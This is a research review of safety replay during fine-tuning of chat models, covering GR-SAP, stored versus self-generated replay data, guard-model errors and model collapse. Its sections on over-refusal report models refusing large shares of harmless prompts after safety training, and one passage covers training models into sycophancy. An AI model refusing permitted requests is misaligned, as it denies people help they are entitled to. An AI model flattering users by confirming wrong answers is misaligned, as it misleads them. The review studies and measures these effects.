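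Zhang and colleagues also provide some evidence on why BeaverTails does harm. Answers labeled "safe" aren't always refusals. In one example, a user asks for ways to slip an insect into someone's food. The dataset's answer plays along with a story about a friend who enjoys eating bugs, while the model itself refused. Replaying the dataset's answer would train the model to go along with a request it had been refusing.

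Long answers seem especially risky. When Zhang and colleagues chose the Aegis examples with the longest answers, Llama-3 answered unsafely 53.74% of the time, compared with 7.50% for random examples and 20.24% with no safety data. They think this is because refusal depends mainly on an answer's opening words, so extra length adds little. That would explain why long answers don't help, but not why they are worse than no safety data. A simpler explanation is that refusals tend to be short, so choosing the longest answers mostly selects ones that engage with the request.

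In another test, the model being fine-tuned rewrote the BeaverTails answers in its own words before training on them. This lowered Llama-3's rate from 59.23% to 21.50%, almost the same as with no safety data. The prompts hadn't changed, so the original answers must have caused most of the harm to Llama-3. Rewriting helped Qwen2.5 less, lowering its rate from 50.08% to 35.38%, still well above the 19.06% without safety data. Rewriting also made Aegis less effective on all three models. Rewriting differs from having the reference model answer the prompt unaided, because the model works from the dataset's answer and can carry over some of a bad answer's content.

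### Harmful scores don't count unnecessary refusals

A model that refused every request would get the best possible harmful score. Fang and colleagues report no measure of over-refusal, so part of the improvement could have come from models refusing harmless requests. Their accuracy tests wouldn't detect this, since a model can answer maths problems normally and still refuse any request that mentions a weapon.

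In experiments by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, Mistral began refusing most of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard while its task scores hardly changed. They also tried one sequence of tasks with Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google chat model that was already very safe. Replaying stored safety answers lowered its harmful score from 2.1 to 1.2 but raised its refusals of harmless OR-Bench-Hard prompts from 79.0% to 91.6%. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that over-refusal on XSTest prompts generally rose as models became safer after GSM8K training.

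Self-generated answers should cause fewer refusals of harmless requests than stored ones, because they include whatever help the model would ordinarily give. But GR-SAP's prompts all come from topics that raise safety concerns, and it replaces the answers that WildGuard flags with refusals. OLMo 2's original data is more balanced because it includes WildJailbreak, which pairs some harmless requests that sound alarming with helpful answers. The original data could therefore be better at keeping OLMo 2 helpful, even though GR-SAP matches it on harmfulness scores. Running XSTest on the trained models would quickly test this.

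### Other comparisons with real data

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the OLMo 2 comparison or a later study comparing self-generated replay with a developer's original safety data. Zhang and colleagues did not test OLMo 2. The nearest comparison concerns general abilities.

Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, compared real and self-generated replay on Qwen3 models with up to four billion parameters. The real replay consisted of examples from four public tests of knowledge, maths, common sense and reading. For the self-generated replay, a frozen copy of the model wrote its own questions and answers for the same four tasks. They measured accuracy on four tasks that were in neither replay set. After Qwen3-4B learned to classify opinions in C-STANCE, its average accuracy on those tasks fell by 4.34 points without replay,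 but rose by 0.86 points with the real examples and by 1.07 points with the self-generated ones. The model learned the new task equally well in all three cases.

The two kinds of replay were less evenly matched when replay replaced some of the new-task examples. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 256 examples and, in the replay versions, swapped 59 of the MedQA examples for replay. Their self-generated replay used real questions, and the model wrote only the answers. Accuracy on MedQA rose by 1.17 points without replay, 0.98 with real replay and 0.49 with self-generated replay. The largest loss on any of the four other tasks was 1.56 points without replay, 0.88 with real replay and 0.68 with self-generated replay. Self-generated replay may therefore have protected old abilities slightly better than real replay and slowed new learning slightly more, but these figures are averages of only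 two runs.

This is encouraging for self-generated replay in general, but the real examples weren't Qwen3's original training data, and none of the tests involved refusals. Choosing the right answer to a science question is quite different from deciding whether to answer at all.

Cho and colleagues also found that averages can hide many changes in individual answers. In one experiment, Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on the four other tasks rose by only 0.05 points after MedQA training, although 3.56% of its answers had gone from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right. The same could happen with refusals. OLMo 2 had a harmful score of 0.60 both before fine-tuning and after replay of its original data, but it might have begun answering some dangerous requests while learning to refuse an equal number of others. Comparing its answers prompt by prompt for both kinds of replay would show whether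 GR-SAP preserves the same refusals as the original data or only a similar number.

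## How faithfully does the replay set copy the original model?

A replay set can be faithful by resembling the data the developer used to align the model or by reproducing the released model's behavior. The two are easy to confuse because alignment training is meant to make a model behave like its data, but a replay set can do well on one and badly on the other. Fang and colleagues show that their synthetic data resembles OLMo 2's original safety data more than public datasets do. They don't show that the resemblance is close, and a model trained partly by reinforcement learning may have no set of ideal answers for a replay set to resemble.

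### The developer's data and the model's behaviour

Suppose a developer trained a model to refuse every question about picking locks, but the released model still answers a third of them. Replaying the model's own responses would preserve its behaviour, including the answers the developer didn't want, while replaying the developer's refusals would be faithful to the original data but change the model. A company that has tested the released model and is happy with it probably cares more about preserving its behaviour, but someone who wants what the developer intended would prefer the original data.

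Fang and colleagues' response revision replaces unsafe answers with refusals. This makes the replay set less faithful to the model, but not necessarily more faithful to the original alignment data, because the revised answers follow WildGuard's standard, which may differ from the developer's.

Two models can also refuse equally often through different internal mechanisms. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared two versions of Llama-3-8B, one after replay with next-token loss on WildJailbreak's answers and one after logit matching. Both refused at least 98% of a set of harmful prompts, compared with 97% before fine-tuning. The researchers then computed each model's refusal direction, the difference between its average internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Removing this direction eliminated 69% of refusals in the original model and 71% after logit matching, but only 6% after next-token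 training.

The model trained with next-token loss apparently refused through a different mechanism, and it also refused far more harmless requests. The difference was smaller for Mistral-7B (32% after logit matching and 19% after next-token training). Neither method used self-generated answers, but a fine-tuner who counts only refusals of harmful prompts could still mistake a changed model for a faithful copy.

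### Separating the prompts from the answers

Fang and colleagues define fidelity to the data as a KL divergence. Let $d(x)$ be the probability of prompt $x$ in the original alignment data and $\mu(y\mid x)$ the probability of answer $y$ to that prompt. In the synthetic data, the prompts follow a different distribution, $\hat d(x)$, and the reference model supplies the answers, with probability $p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The probability of a whole example is the product of the two parts, so the original data $C$ and the synthetic data $\hat C$ differ by

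$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(C\,\|\,\hat C)=\sum_{x,y} d(x)\,\mu(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{d(x)\,\mu(y\mid x)}{\hat d(x)\,p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so this splits in two. The part about prompts doesn't depend on $y$, and the probabilities of all the answers to a prompt add up to 1, which leaves

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(C\,\|\,\hat C)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,\hat d)+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mu(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

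The first term is the query shift, the difference between the two sets of prompts. The second is the alignment residual, the difference between the original answers and the reference model's answers to the original prompts.

Here is an example of query shift. Suppose that 50% of the original prompts concern violence, 30% fraud and 20% self-harm, while the synthetic prompts are split 60%, 38% and 2%. With natural logarithms, the divergence is

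$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.6}+0.3\log\frac{0.3}{0.38}+0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.02}\approx-0.09-0.07+0.46=0.30$$

The nearly missing topic, self-harm, contributes 0.46 nats to the divergence, and the other two topics slightly reduce the total. If the synthetic set had no prompts about self-harm, the last term would divide by zero and the divergence would be infinite.

Extra topics increase the divergence much less than missing topics do. If half of the synthetic prompts concerned subjects that the developer never used, and the other half kept the original proportions, the divergence would be $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats. By this measure, when a fine-tuner is unsure what the developer covered, a topic list that is too broad is better than one that is too narrow.

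The model may still refuse some requests on the missing topic even when the divergence is infinite. KL divergence treats the topics as unrelated, but training the model to refuse one kind of harmful request may well help it refuse another. Fang and colleagues' bound on the safety gap measures query shift by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. That distance is 0.18 in the example and can't exceed 1, so a missing topic alone doesn't make the bound infinite.

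### How similar are the prompts?

Fang and colleagues describe the query shift as minimal, based on a comparison with OLMo 2's original safety data. They use a similarity score from *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when two collections of text are more alike.

To compute it, a language model first turns each text into an embedding. A clustering algorithm groups similar embeddings, and the share of each collection in each cluster gives two histograms, $P$ and $Q$. The method then compares both histograms with mixtures of the two, $R_\lambda=\lambda P+(1-\lambda)Q$, where $\lambda$ is the share of $P$ in the mixture. As $\lambda$ varies between 0 and 1, the points

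$$\left(e^{-c\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|R_\lambda)},\;e^{-c\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|R_\lambda)}\right)$$

trace a curve, and the area under it is the score. The scaling factor $c$ determines how severely the score penalises differences. Because every mixture contains some of both collections, a missing topic can't produce an infinite divergence.

Fang and colleagues sampled 10,000 examples from each dataset. The table also includes OLMo 2's harmful score after fine-tuning with each replay source, averaged over the study's five tasks.

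| Dataset | Similarity of prompts | Similarity of answers | Harmful score after replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 0.316 | 0.219 | 2.53 |
| BeaverTails | 0.309 | 0.265 | 14.01 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.252 | 0.249 | – |
| Average of the public sets | 0.293 | 0.244 | – |
| GR-SAP | 0.455 | 0.646 | 0.50 |

GR-SAP's data was the most similar to the original. The standard deviations were all below 0.01, so the ranking isn't due to chance. But the ranking doesn't show that the difference between GR-SAP's data and the original is small. The *MAUVE* documentation recommends the score for relative comparisons and calls its absolute value "less meaningful", because it depends on settings such as the scaling factor.

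If each topic in the three-topic example formed one cluster, the score would be about 0.98 with the scaling factor of 2 that Fang and colleagues used, and about 0.89 with a factor of 5. With a factor of 2, even a synthetic set split 60%, 40% and 0% would score about 0.94. GR-SAP's prompts scored 0.455, which suggests a considerably larger difference than losing a fifth of the topics. Some of that difference could come from wording or length, which may matter little for safety. The score between two random halves of OLMo 2's original data would be a useful reference point, since it is roughly the best any substitute could achieve.

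Similarity also doesn't predict protection very well. Aegis and BeaverTails have almost the same prompt scores, and BeaverTails has a slightly higher answer score, but replaying BeaverTails left OLMo 2 far less safe than replaying Aegis. Two answers to the same dangerous request can use mostly the same words even when one helps and the other doesn't.

Fang and colleagues scored GR-SAP's data before any filtering or response revision, so that the processing would not artificially change the similarity. The replay set they used for training therefore differed somewhat from the set they scored. This probably matters little for OLMo 2, because the raw data protected that model about as well as the processed data did.

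### Is the difference in answers negligible?

Fang and colleagues don't measure the alignment residual. They argue that it must be negligible because large language models can represent their training data well and because alignment training reduces the same quantity. The second point follows from the definition, since for any prompt

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[-\log p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]-H(\mu)$$

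The first term is the average next-token loss on the original answers. $H(\mu)$ is their entropy, or how much the original answers to the same prompt vary. Supervised fine-tuning lowers the residual by lowering the loss, but it isn't guaranteed to bring the residual close to zero.

Taken literally, the residual could be quite large. Suppose the data contains one 80-token refusal for a prompt, and the model's average loss on it is 0.5 nats per token. The total loss is 40 nats, more than a hundred times the query shift in the example. Most of that would probably come from differences in wording, which matter far less than whether the model refuses. A fine-tuner mainly needs the model's decisions to match those in the original data, and KL divergence over whole answers is a poor measure of that.

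The answer score of 0.646 doesn't measure the residual either. The residual compares two answers to the same original prompt, but this score compares OLMo 2's answers to synthetic prompts with the original answers to other prompts. Differences between the prompts also affect the score, because Fang and colleagues embedded each answer together with its prompt.

Researchers could easily test OLMo 2 directly by giving it the original safety prompts and counting how often it refuses where the original answer refused and helps where the original answer helped. Its average loss on the original answers would also give an upper limit on the residual, because entropy can't be negative.

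### How much of the original data can a model reproduce?

Barbero and colleagues tried to recover the training examples themselves. They define alignment data broadly, to include maths and reasoning as well as safety. Their main experiment used the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, whose supervised fine-tuning set has about 939,000 examples. They sampled a million texts from the model, starting each from the opening of a user's turn, and searched the fine-tuning set for the nearest match to each.

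The amount recovered depends on what counts as a match. Barbero and colleagues compared spelling by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other, and found almost no matches at the usual cutoff of 0.90 similarity. They also compared embeddings, with a cutoff of 0.95 that they chose by reading examples, and found at least ten times as many matches. The model once reproduced a question about simple interest on a bank loan almost word for word, with the right answer, but left out the original's five answer options and some working. The spelling similarity was therefore only 0.43, while the embedding similarity was 0.97.

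A cutoff of 0.95 is a matter of judgement, and a lower one would find more matches. The looser definition of a match seems reasonable for maths, because a problem with different numbers is still much the same exercise. It is riskier for safety, where a small change of wording can make a harmless request harmful.

The model also reproduced some examples much more closely than others. It did best on those that resembled material from earlier training stages or appeared in many versions. More sampling can only improve coverage, but unusual examples will probably stay rare. If the developer wrote only a few examples about an obscure danger, those could easily be among the last that a model reproduces.

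Barbero and colleagues then trained two copies of the pre-alignment seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2, one on the original data and the other on about 930,000 extracted examples. They used Gemini 2.5, a Google model, to filter and process the extracted examples.

| Test | Original data | Extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 49.44 | 51.61 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 61.23 | 60.52 |
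| MATH (competition maths) | 20.77 | 17.05 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 73.77 | 78.47 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 25.29 | 24.90 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 51.10 | 55.29 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 66.17 | 50.28 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 59.45 | 59.23 |

The extracted data restored most of the performance and did better than the original on three tests. Gemini may have contributed to these results by removing bad examples or improving others. The exception was IFEval, where the score was almost 16 points lower. Barbero and colleagues suspect that the model generated too few examples of that kind. If so, this is a case of query shift, because a shortage of one kind of prompt in the sample led to a weaker skill.

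None of the eight tests measures refusals. The experiment also taught the skills to a model that had no alignment training, which is harder than preserving them in a model that already has them, so replay data with the same gap might do less damage to instruction following.

### Behaviour without a dataset of ideal answers

In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies prompts and a way to score answers, and the model writes the answers during training. Those answers shape the model's behaviour, but the developer may never have stored them.

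If training includes a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ that holds the model near its starting distribution $p_0$, and the reward for an answer is $R(x,y)$, the ideal result is

$$p^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the model starts out equally likely to refuse or comply with a request, a refusal earns a reward of 1, compliance earns 0, and the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is 0.5. Refusal becomes $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as compliance, so the model refuses 88% of the time. That figure depends on the reward, the penalty and the starting model together, and no dataset contains it, so it can't be extracted from one.

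For such a model, neither $\mu$ in the decomposition nor the alignment residual has a clear meaning. A fine-tuner could compare the replay answers with the data from an earlier supervised stage, but the developer ran reinforcement learning to move the model away from those answers. Preference training on pairs of answers has a similar problem, because the better answer in a pair is only better than the other one. The decomposition suits Fang and colleagues' version of OLMo 2, which had received only supervised fine-tuning.

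Sampling from a model can still recover prompts from its training data. Barbero and colleagues sampled 100,000 texts from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning on maths and reasoning questions with final answers but no intermediate reasoning. The samples included a polynomial division problem that matched a training question word for word, followed by the model's own reasoning and the correct answer. Reinforcement learning had also made many of the training questions more probable, in some cases raising the probability from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$, although the training doesn't directly reward the model for predicting questions. Barbero and colleagues have no firm explanation for this increase.

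They also trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on 57,000 questions, extracted a synthetic set of the same size from the trained model, and used it to train a fresh copy of Qwen. The fresh copy did about as well as the first model on four maths tests. This worked because a program can check a maths answer, so the extracted questions and answers were enough to run the training again. A third-party fine-tuner who recovered the prompts from a developer's safety training would still lack the reward model that scored the answers, so the released model's behaviour is the best remaining record of what the model learned from that training.

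### What a set of refusals leaves out

Most of a chat model's behaviour does not involve refusing requests. Alignment training also affects the model's tone, whether it admits uncertainty or corrects a user's mistake, how much it helps with borderline requests, and how it behaves over a long conversation. Fang and colleagues suggest that GR-SAP could be extended to preserve other forms of alignment, but leave this to future work.

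Published measurements of these qualities after self-generated replay are hard to find. The closest evidence is in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which studied how far a newly trained behaviour spreads beyond the system prompt used in training. One of the behaviours was sycophancy. In every training example, the user proposes a correct solution to a problem, and the model praises the user before solving it. The test measured how often the trained model confirmed incorrect solutions. The training data contains none of the harm that a guard model detects, so the harmful score could stay the same while the model became less honest. A replay set of refusals would contain no examples of the model telling a user that an answer is wrong.

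Across 120 fine-tuned models, behaviours usually spread more widely when the training prompt put the model in a state close to its default persona, the way it behaves without special instructions. Distance from the default correlated with narrower spread, at 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Ordinary fine-tuning often uses no system prompt or a generic one, so any unwanted change of tone would be likely to appear almost everywhere.

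Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that a model's own text can convey its tone even when the subject is unrelated. They gave a model a "playful" system prompt and trained it on general web text to respond as it did without that prompt. The model's distance from its default persona, measured by internal activations, fell from 0.0221 to 0.0014. Replaying ordinary self-generated dialogues might therefore preserve tone better than replaying refusals alone.

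In the same experiment, they later taught the model sycophancy under the playful prompt. Its sycophancy rate under that prompt differed from its average rate under other prompts by only 5.6 points, compared with 26.0 without the earlier training. Replay could therefore make a product's persona less distinct from the default one, so a fine-tuner whose product depends on a particular system prompt should probably generate some of the replay answers under that prompt.

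Behavior over several turns may be the hardest to cover. After a refusal, a user might rephrase the request, add a plausible reason or return to it later, and the right response can depend on everything said so far. GR-SAP's examples are single exchanges, so they don't cover these cases. A fine-tuner could collect user messages from longer conversations and have the reference model reply to each in turn, although the later messages might not fit the new replies. Comparing the fine-tuned model's replies with the reference model's at each turn would then show whether the two begin to differ only after the first exchange.

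## Does replay pass on the original model's mistakes?

Replay from a frozen reference model passes on its mistakes, because training on a model's answers teaches whatever those answers contain. The sampling settings affect how often the mistakes appear, and a fine-tuner can remove or correct them before training. For Llama-3, Fang and colleagues got most of their safety improvement from correcting answers and very little from copying them. But correction needs a guard model to identify the wrong answers, and it can make the fine-tuned model refuse too much. These points apply to a single round of replay, and errors may build up differently when each updated model generates the next replay set.

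### An exact copy keeps the errors

Suppose the reference model wrongly complies with a certain kind of harmful request 5% of the time. About 50 of every 1,000 replay answers to such requests will then comply. If the model in training complies with probability $q$, the average next-token loss on that decision is

$$L(q)=-0.05\log q-0.95\log(1-q)$$

which is lowest at $q=0.05$. If the new task has raised $q$ to 0.15, replay pulls it back towards 0.05 and no further. If the new task happens to have lowered $q$ to 0.02, replay pushes it up again. KL divergence has its minimum in the same place.

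Replay also passes on the original model's unnecessary refusals. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, fine-tuning made Llama-3-8B much less safe and accidentally removed most of its over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard. Replay with logit matching undid both changes.

A model's mistakes are often intermittent, so they are easy to miss. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 5,000 disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and sampled 64 answers to each. Three guard models voted on whether each answer was safe. The model never answered unsafely on 2,607 prompts, always did on 5, and sometimes did on the other 2,388. If a prompt produces an unsafe answer 5% of the time, a fine-tuner who samples one answer has a 95% chance of getting a safe one and concluding that the model handles the prompt correctly.

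### Sampling settings change the copy

Sampling at a temperature $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p_i'=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Fang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach 95% of the probability.

Suppose a single token decides whether the model refuses or complies. If the model refuses with probability 0.95, a temperature of 0.8 turns the 95/5 split into about 97.5/2.5. The top-p setting then removes the compliant token, so the mistake doesn't appear in the replay set. But if the model complies with probability 0.6, the 60/40 split becomes about 62/38 and top-p removes nothing. With these settings, either option disappears if its original probability is below about 9%, so refusals disappear if the model almost always complies.

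In practice, a model can begin a refusal in several ways, so the most likely opening may not belong to the most likely decision. Suppose that "Sure" has a probability of 0.4 and three refusal openings have 0.2 each. At a temperature of 1, the model refuses 60% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.8 favours "Sure", the most likely single token, and raises the share of compliant answers from 40% to about 44%.

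Low-temperature sampling tends to remove rare mistakes and strengthen common ones. Fang and colleagues didn't compare temperatures, so their results don't show how much this happens in whole answers. Their settings didn't remove every mistake, since WildGuard flagged some of the sampled answers as unsafe.

### Removing unsafe answers or correcting them

Fang and colleagues tried leaving unsafe answers in the replay set, removing them, and replacing them with refusals. In the third approach, which they call response revision, they send the model the same request again, followed by a statement that it is harmful and an instruction to refuse. They then add the new answer to the replay set with the original request, without the added instruction. ThinkSafe uses a similar instruction for all its harmful prompts, whereas GR-SAP uses it only when the model's ordinary answer was unsafe.

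The table gives harmful scores averaged over four safety tests and, after training, over five tasks.

| Replay answers | Llama-3 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (Before fine-tuning) | 3.73 | 0.60 |
| No replay | 6.28 | 0.95 |
| Raw answers | 5.91 | 0.55 |
| Unsafe answers removed | 4.99 | 0.55 |
| Unsafe answers revised | 0.58 | 0.50 |

OLMo 2, which made few mistakes to begin with, needed no correction.

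Llama-3's score was 5.70 points lower with revised answers than without replay, an improvement. Raw replay accounted for 0.37 of those points, and removing the unsafe answers (along with some filtering of the prompts) added another 0.92. The remaining 4.41 points, more than three-quarters of the improvement, appeared only when refusals replaced the unsafe answers, so for this model GR-SAP worked mainly as extra safety training.

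Raw replay looks even weaker on individual tasks. It clearly helped after GSM8K, where Llama-3's score fell from 9.24 to 6.36. On the other four tasks it changed the score by less than a point, and on three of those four the score was slightly higher than without replay. A faithful copy of the original model's behaviour should have moved all five scores back towards 3.73. This may be because the replay set didn't cover the situations in which the model was getting worse. GR-SAP's requests are fairly direct, while most of Llama-3's unsafe answers come from WildJailbreak's disguised requests. Still, the unsafe answers left in the raw data did no great damage.

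Removing the unsafe answers helps so little because it also removes the prompts that the model handles badly, leaving mostly examples of what it already does well. The filter that Lee and colleagues tried on Qwen3-8B seems to have failed for the same reason.

Zhang and colleagues tested the value of difficult prompts more directly. They gave three models harmful prompts from Aegis and separated the easy ones, which the model refused, from the hard ones, which it answered unsafely. They then paired every prompt with the same one-sentence refusal and mixed either the easy or the hard examples into fine-tuning. The hard examples led to fewer unsafe answers in all three models, and the wording of the refusal can't explain the difference.

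They also developed a finer measure that uses the model's internal activations to estimate how much more a dataset's answer resembles a refusal than the model's own answer does. Adding the BeaverTails examples with the largest differences, equal to 1% of the task data, gave Llama-3 an average unsafe rate of 13.70%, compared with 59.23% for randomly chosen examples. Some of that improvement must come from avoiding BeaverTails' bad answers, so this result is weaker evidence than the experiment with identical refusals that hard prompts help.

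Fang and colleagues aim to make revised refusals half of the replay set, although a random sample would usually contain less than a tenth. Their ablation both changes the unsafe answers and greatly increases the share of difficult prompts, so it doesn't show how well revision would work at the natural frequency of mistakes.

### The guard model's standard replaces the developer's

Response revision corrects whatever the guard model classifies as a mistake. Replacing Llama-3's murder scene for a crime novel with a refusal teaches the fine-tuned model to refuse such requests from novelists, although Meta may have been happy for Llama-3 to help them. In another example from Fang and colleagues, Mistral was asked for a passage ridiculing a specific individual and wrote a mock-pompous attack on an invented "Mr. Foolishman". Whether either answer needs correcting depends on the policy, and WildGuard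 applies its own rather than the original developer's.

Guard models also make plain errors. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared several of them on equal numbers of harmful and harmless items from public benchmarks. WildGuard wrongly flagged 13.1% of the harmless items and missed 10.9% of the harmful ones. Llama-Guard-3 wrongly flagged fewer harmless items (4.8%) but missed 34.5% of the harmful ones. Many of the items were user prompts rather than model answers. Some also overlapped with WildGuard's training data, which probably made its results look better.

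These rates can't apply unchanged to GR-SAP, because a false-alarm rate of 13.1% would by itself flag more than 10% of answers, which Fang and colleagues give as the usual upper limit. But even a much lower rate could matter, because most of the answers are safe. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are unsafe, and the guard catches 45 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other 950. It would then flag about 93 answers, just over half of them acceptable. If revised refusals fill half of the replay set, about a quarter of the set would train the model to refuse requests it had been right to answer. The 5 unsafe answers the guard missed would stay in the set as examples of good behaviour.

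These numbers are hypothetical, and the true share of mistaken corrections could be much smaller. People could estimate it reasonably well by reading a hundred or so of the flagged answers.

Some apparent guard errors are disagreements about policy. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that many apparent false alarms from its classifier were defensible because the benchmark's label was doubtful. An audit in *CourtGuard* (2026) traces many disputes over labels in the WildGuard dataset to harmless prompts with alarming words and to borderline cases where WildGuard's harm policy differs from those of other organisations. A more accurate guard model wouldn't settle such cases, because someone has to choose the policy. That choice can also greatly affect how much is revised, since WildGuard flagged far more of Mistral's answers than Llama-Guard-3 did.

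### Correcting one kind of mistake can cause another

Fang and colleagues didn't test for over-refusal, but Gupta and colleagues did in a related experiment on the same Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used LoRA to fine-tune the model on the prompts that most often produced unsafe answers, each paired with one of the model's own safe answers. In another version, they added an equal number of harmless prompts that look like attempts to get around the model's safety training, paired with its own helpful answers. A control version used the model's ordinary answers to ordinary harmless prompts. All figures are percentages.

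| Training data | Unsafe answers, WildJailbreak | Refusals, harmless lookalikes | Refusals, plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before fine-tuning) | 11.5 | 22.4 | 4.5 |
| Ordinary answers (control) | 12.8 | 32.4 | 4.7 |
| Safe answers to hard prompts | 2.1 | 83.8 | 32.0 |
| The same, plus harmless lookalikes | 5.1 | 49.0 | 14.3 |

Training on safe answers to hard prompts nearly eliminated unsafe answers, but the model then refused most harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones and almost a third of plain harmless prompts. The model had written every training answer itself, so self-generated data doesn't prevent over-refusal when the selection favours refusals. Adding harmless lookalikes to the training data only partly fixed the over-refusal.

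Even a replay set without any deliberate correction can change a model's refusals. In theory, training a model on its own unaltered answers has no effect on average. In the control, however, refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones rose by 10 points, and unsafe answers on ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests, rose from 1.1% to 6.8%. Gupta and colleagues used only one sampled answer per prompt, which gives a noisy training signal, and none of the control prompts concerned safety.

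GR-SAP should cause less over-refusal than this because revised refusals make up at most about 5% of its training examples and the learning rate is low. However, it lowered Llama-3's harmful score on WildJailbreak to 0.86 after GSM8K training, compared with the 2.1% Gupta and colleagues reached from a similar starting point. The studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but such a low score is a good reason to suspect that the model also refuses many harmless requests.

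*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes over-refusal to surface features that harmful and harmless requests share. A model trained to refuse the harmful ones learns to associate those features with refusal. When the harmless training examples were less similar to the harmful ones, refusals rose and successful attacks fell. If a replay set includes revised refusals about weapons, adding harmless questions about weapons should therefore help more than adding harmless ones about cooking.

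The source of the helpful answers may matter too. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on refusals of harmful requests and answers to ordinary ones. Replacing another model's answers to the ordinary requests with Qwen's own verified answers reduced over-refusal on XSTest from 15.2% to 5.2% in one version and from 25.2% to 4.4% in another. Unsafe answers increased modestly. The prompts for the two sets of answers overlapped only partly, so they could account for some of the difference.

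GR-SAP corrects only unsafe compliance and leaves unnecessary refusals in the replay set. The method in *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) addresses both. The model writes a safety guideline, applies it to test prompts, and collects the harmful prompts it missed and the harmless ones it refused. It then rewrites the guideline to fix both kinds of error and is trained to follow the revised guideline without being shown it. A fine-tuner could similarly check the reference model's answers to harmless prompts as well as harmful ones.

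Unnecessary refusals may be harder to correct by sampling again. Gupta and colleagues sampled four answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of a set of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, and the model refused 17.5% of the time. If every prompt had been equally likely to be refused, almost none would have been refused all four times, but about 9% were. Those prompts account for roughly half of all the refusals. For many of them, the model would probably need to be told explicitly to help before it wrote a usable answer.

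## What happens when each new model writes the next replay set?

A company that fine-tunes a chat model once will probably do it again as its data and products change. Each update needs a replay set, which the company can generate with either the model it originally downloaded or its own latest version. The latest version is already running and has been trained on the company's own data, but its answers also reflect any damage from earlier updates, and the next model will train on those answers. Most of the evidence favours the original model, but much of it comes from training methods that only resemble replay, and nobody appears to have published a comparison of the two sources that measures refusals.

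### How small changes add up

Replay limits drift without stopping it. Suppose each updated model complies with harmful requests one percentage point more often than the model that wrote its replay set. If the original complies 5% of the time and writes every replay set, each new version ends up at about 6%. If each version writes the replay set for the next, the rate is 6% after the first update and 10% after the fifth. A company that compared each version only with the one before would see a one-point rise each time, which is easy to dismiss.

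Sampling settings can add up in the same way. If the original model writes every replay set at a temperature of 0.8, and each new model fits its set exactly, a 60/40 lean towards one answer becomes about 62/38 and stays there. If each new model writes the next set, every round raises the odds to the power 1/0.8, or 1.25, so after $n$ rounds the odds are

$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1.25^{n}}$$

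After five rounds the split is about 78/22, the same as sampling the original model once at a temperature of 0.33. After ten it is about 98/2. A top-p of 0.95 would remove the less likely answer in the ninth round, even if that answer is the refusal. The change would be slower in real models because they don't fit a replay set exactly. Sampling at a temperature of 1 avoids this bias toward the more likely answer.

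Replay can work over a short chain of models. In *LAMOL*, each updated GPT-2 wrote the next replay set, but the chain had only two rounds of replay, and the scores measured skills rather than refusals.

### Model collapse

Research on model collapse covers much longer chains. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) defines model collapse as the decline in generative models' performance as successive generations train on more and more AI-generated data. In the best-known demonstration, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained each model on the previous model's output. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), events that were rare in the original data vanished and the models' behaviour narrowed.

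Rare behaviour can be lost because a finite sample may not include it. A replay set of 717 answers, the size Fang and colleagues used for GSM8K, has about a 49% chance of containing no example of something that appears in one answer in a thousand. A model that exactly fitted a set with no examples would lose the behaviour, and no later model in the chain could get it back.

*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) defines total collapse as the extreme case in which a model has converged on a single token. Xie and Hu write that a loop with no original data ends in total collapse, and that the probability of converging on each outcome equals its original share. Even at a temperature of 1, a 60/40 split would eventually become all the majority answer in 60% of chains and all the minority answer in the rest. Sampling noise acts slowly, though. If all 717 answers concerned the same decision,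 noise would typically move the split by about 4 percentage points in five rounds, while a temperature of 0.8 would move it by nearly 18. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats the chain as a random walk of the model's parameters and also finds that biased estimation speeds up collapse.

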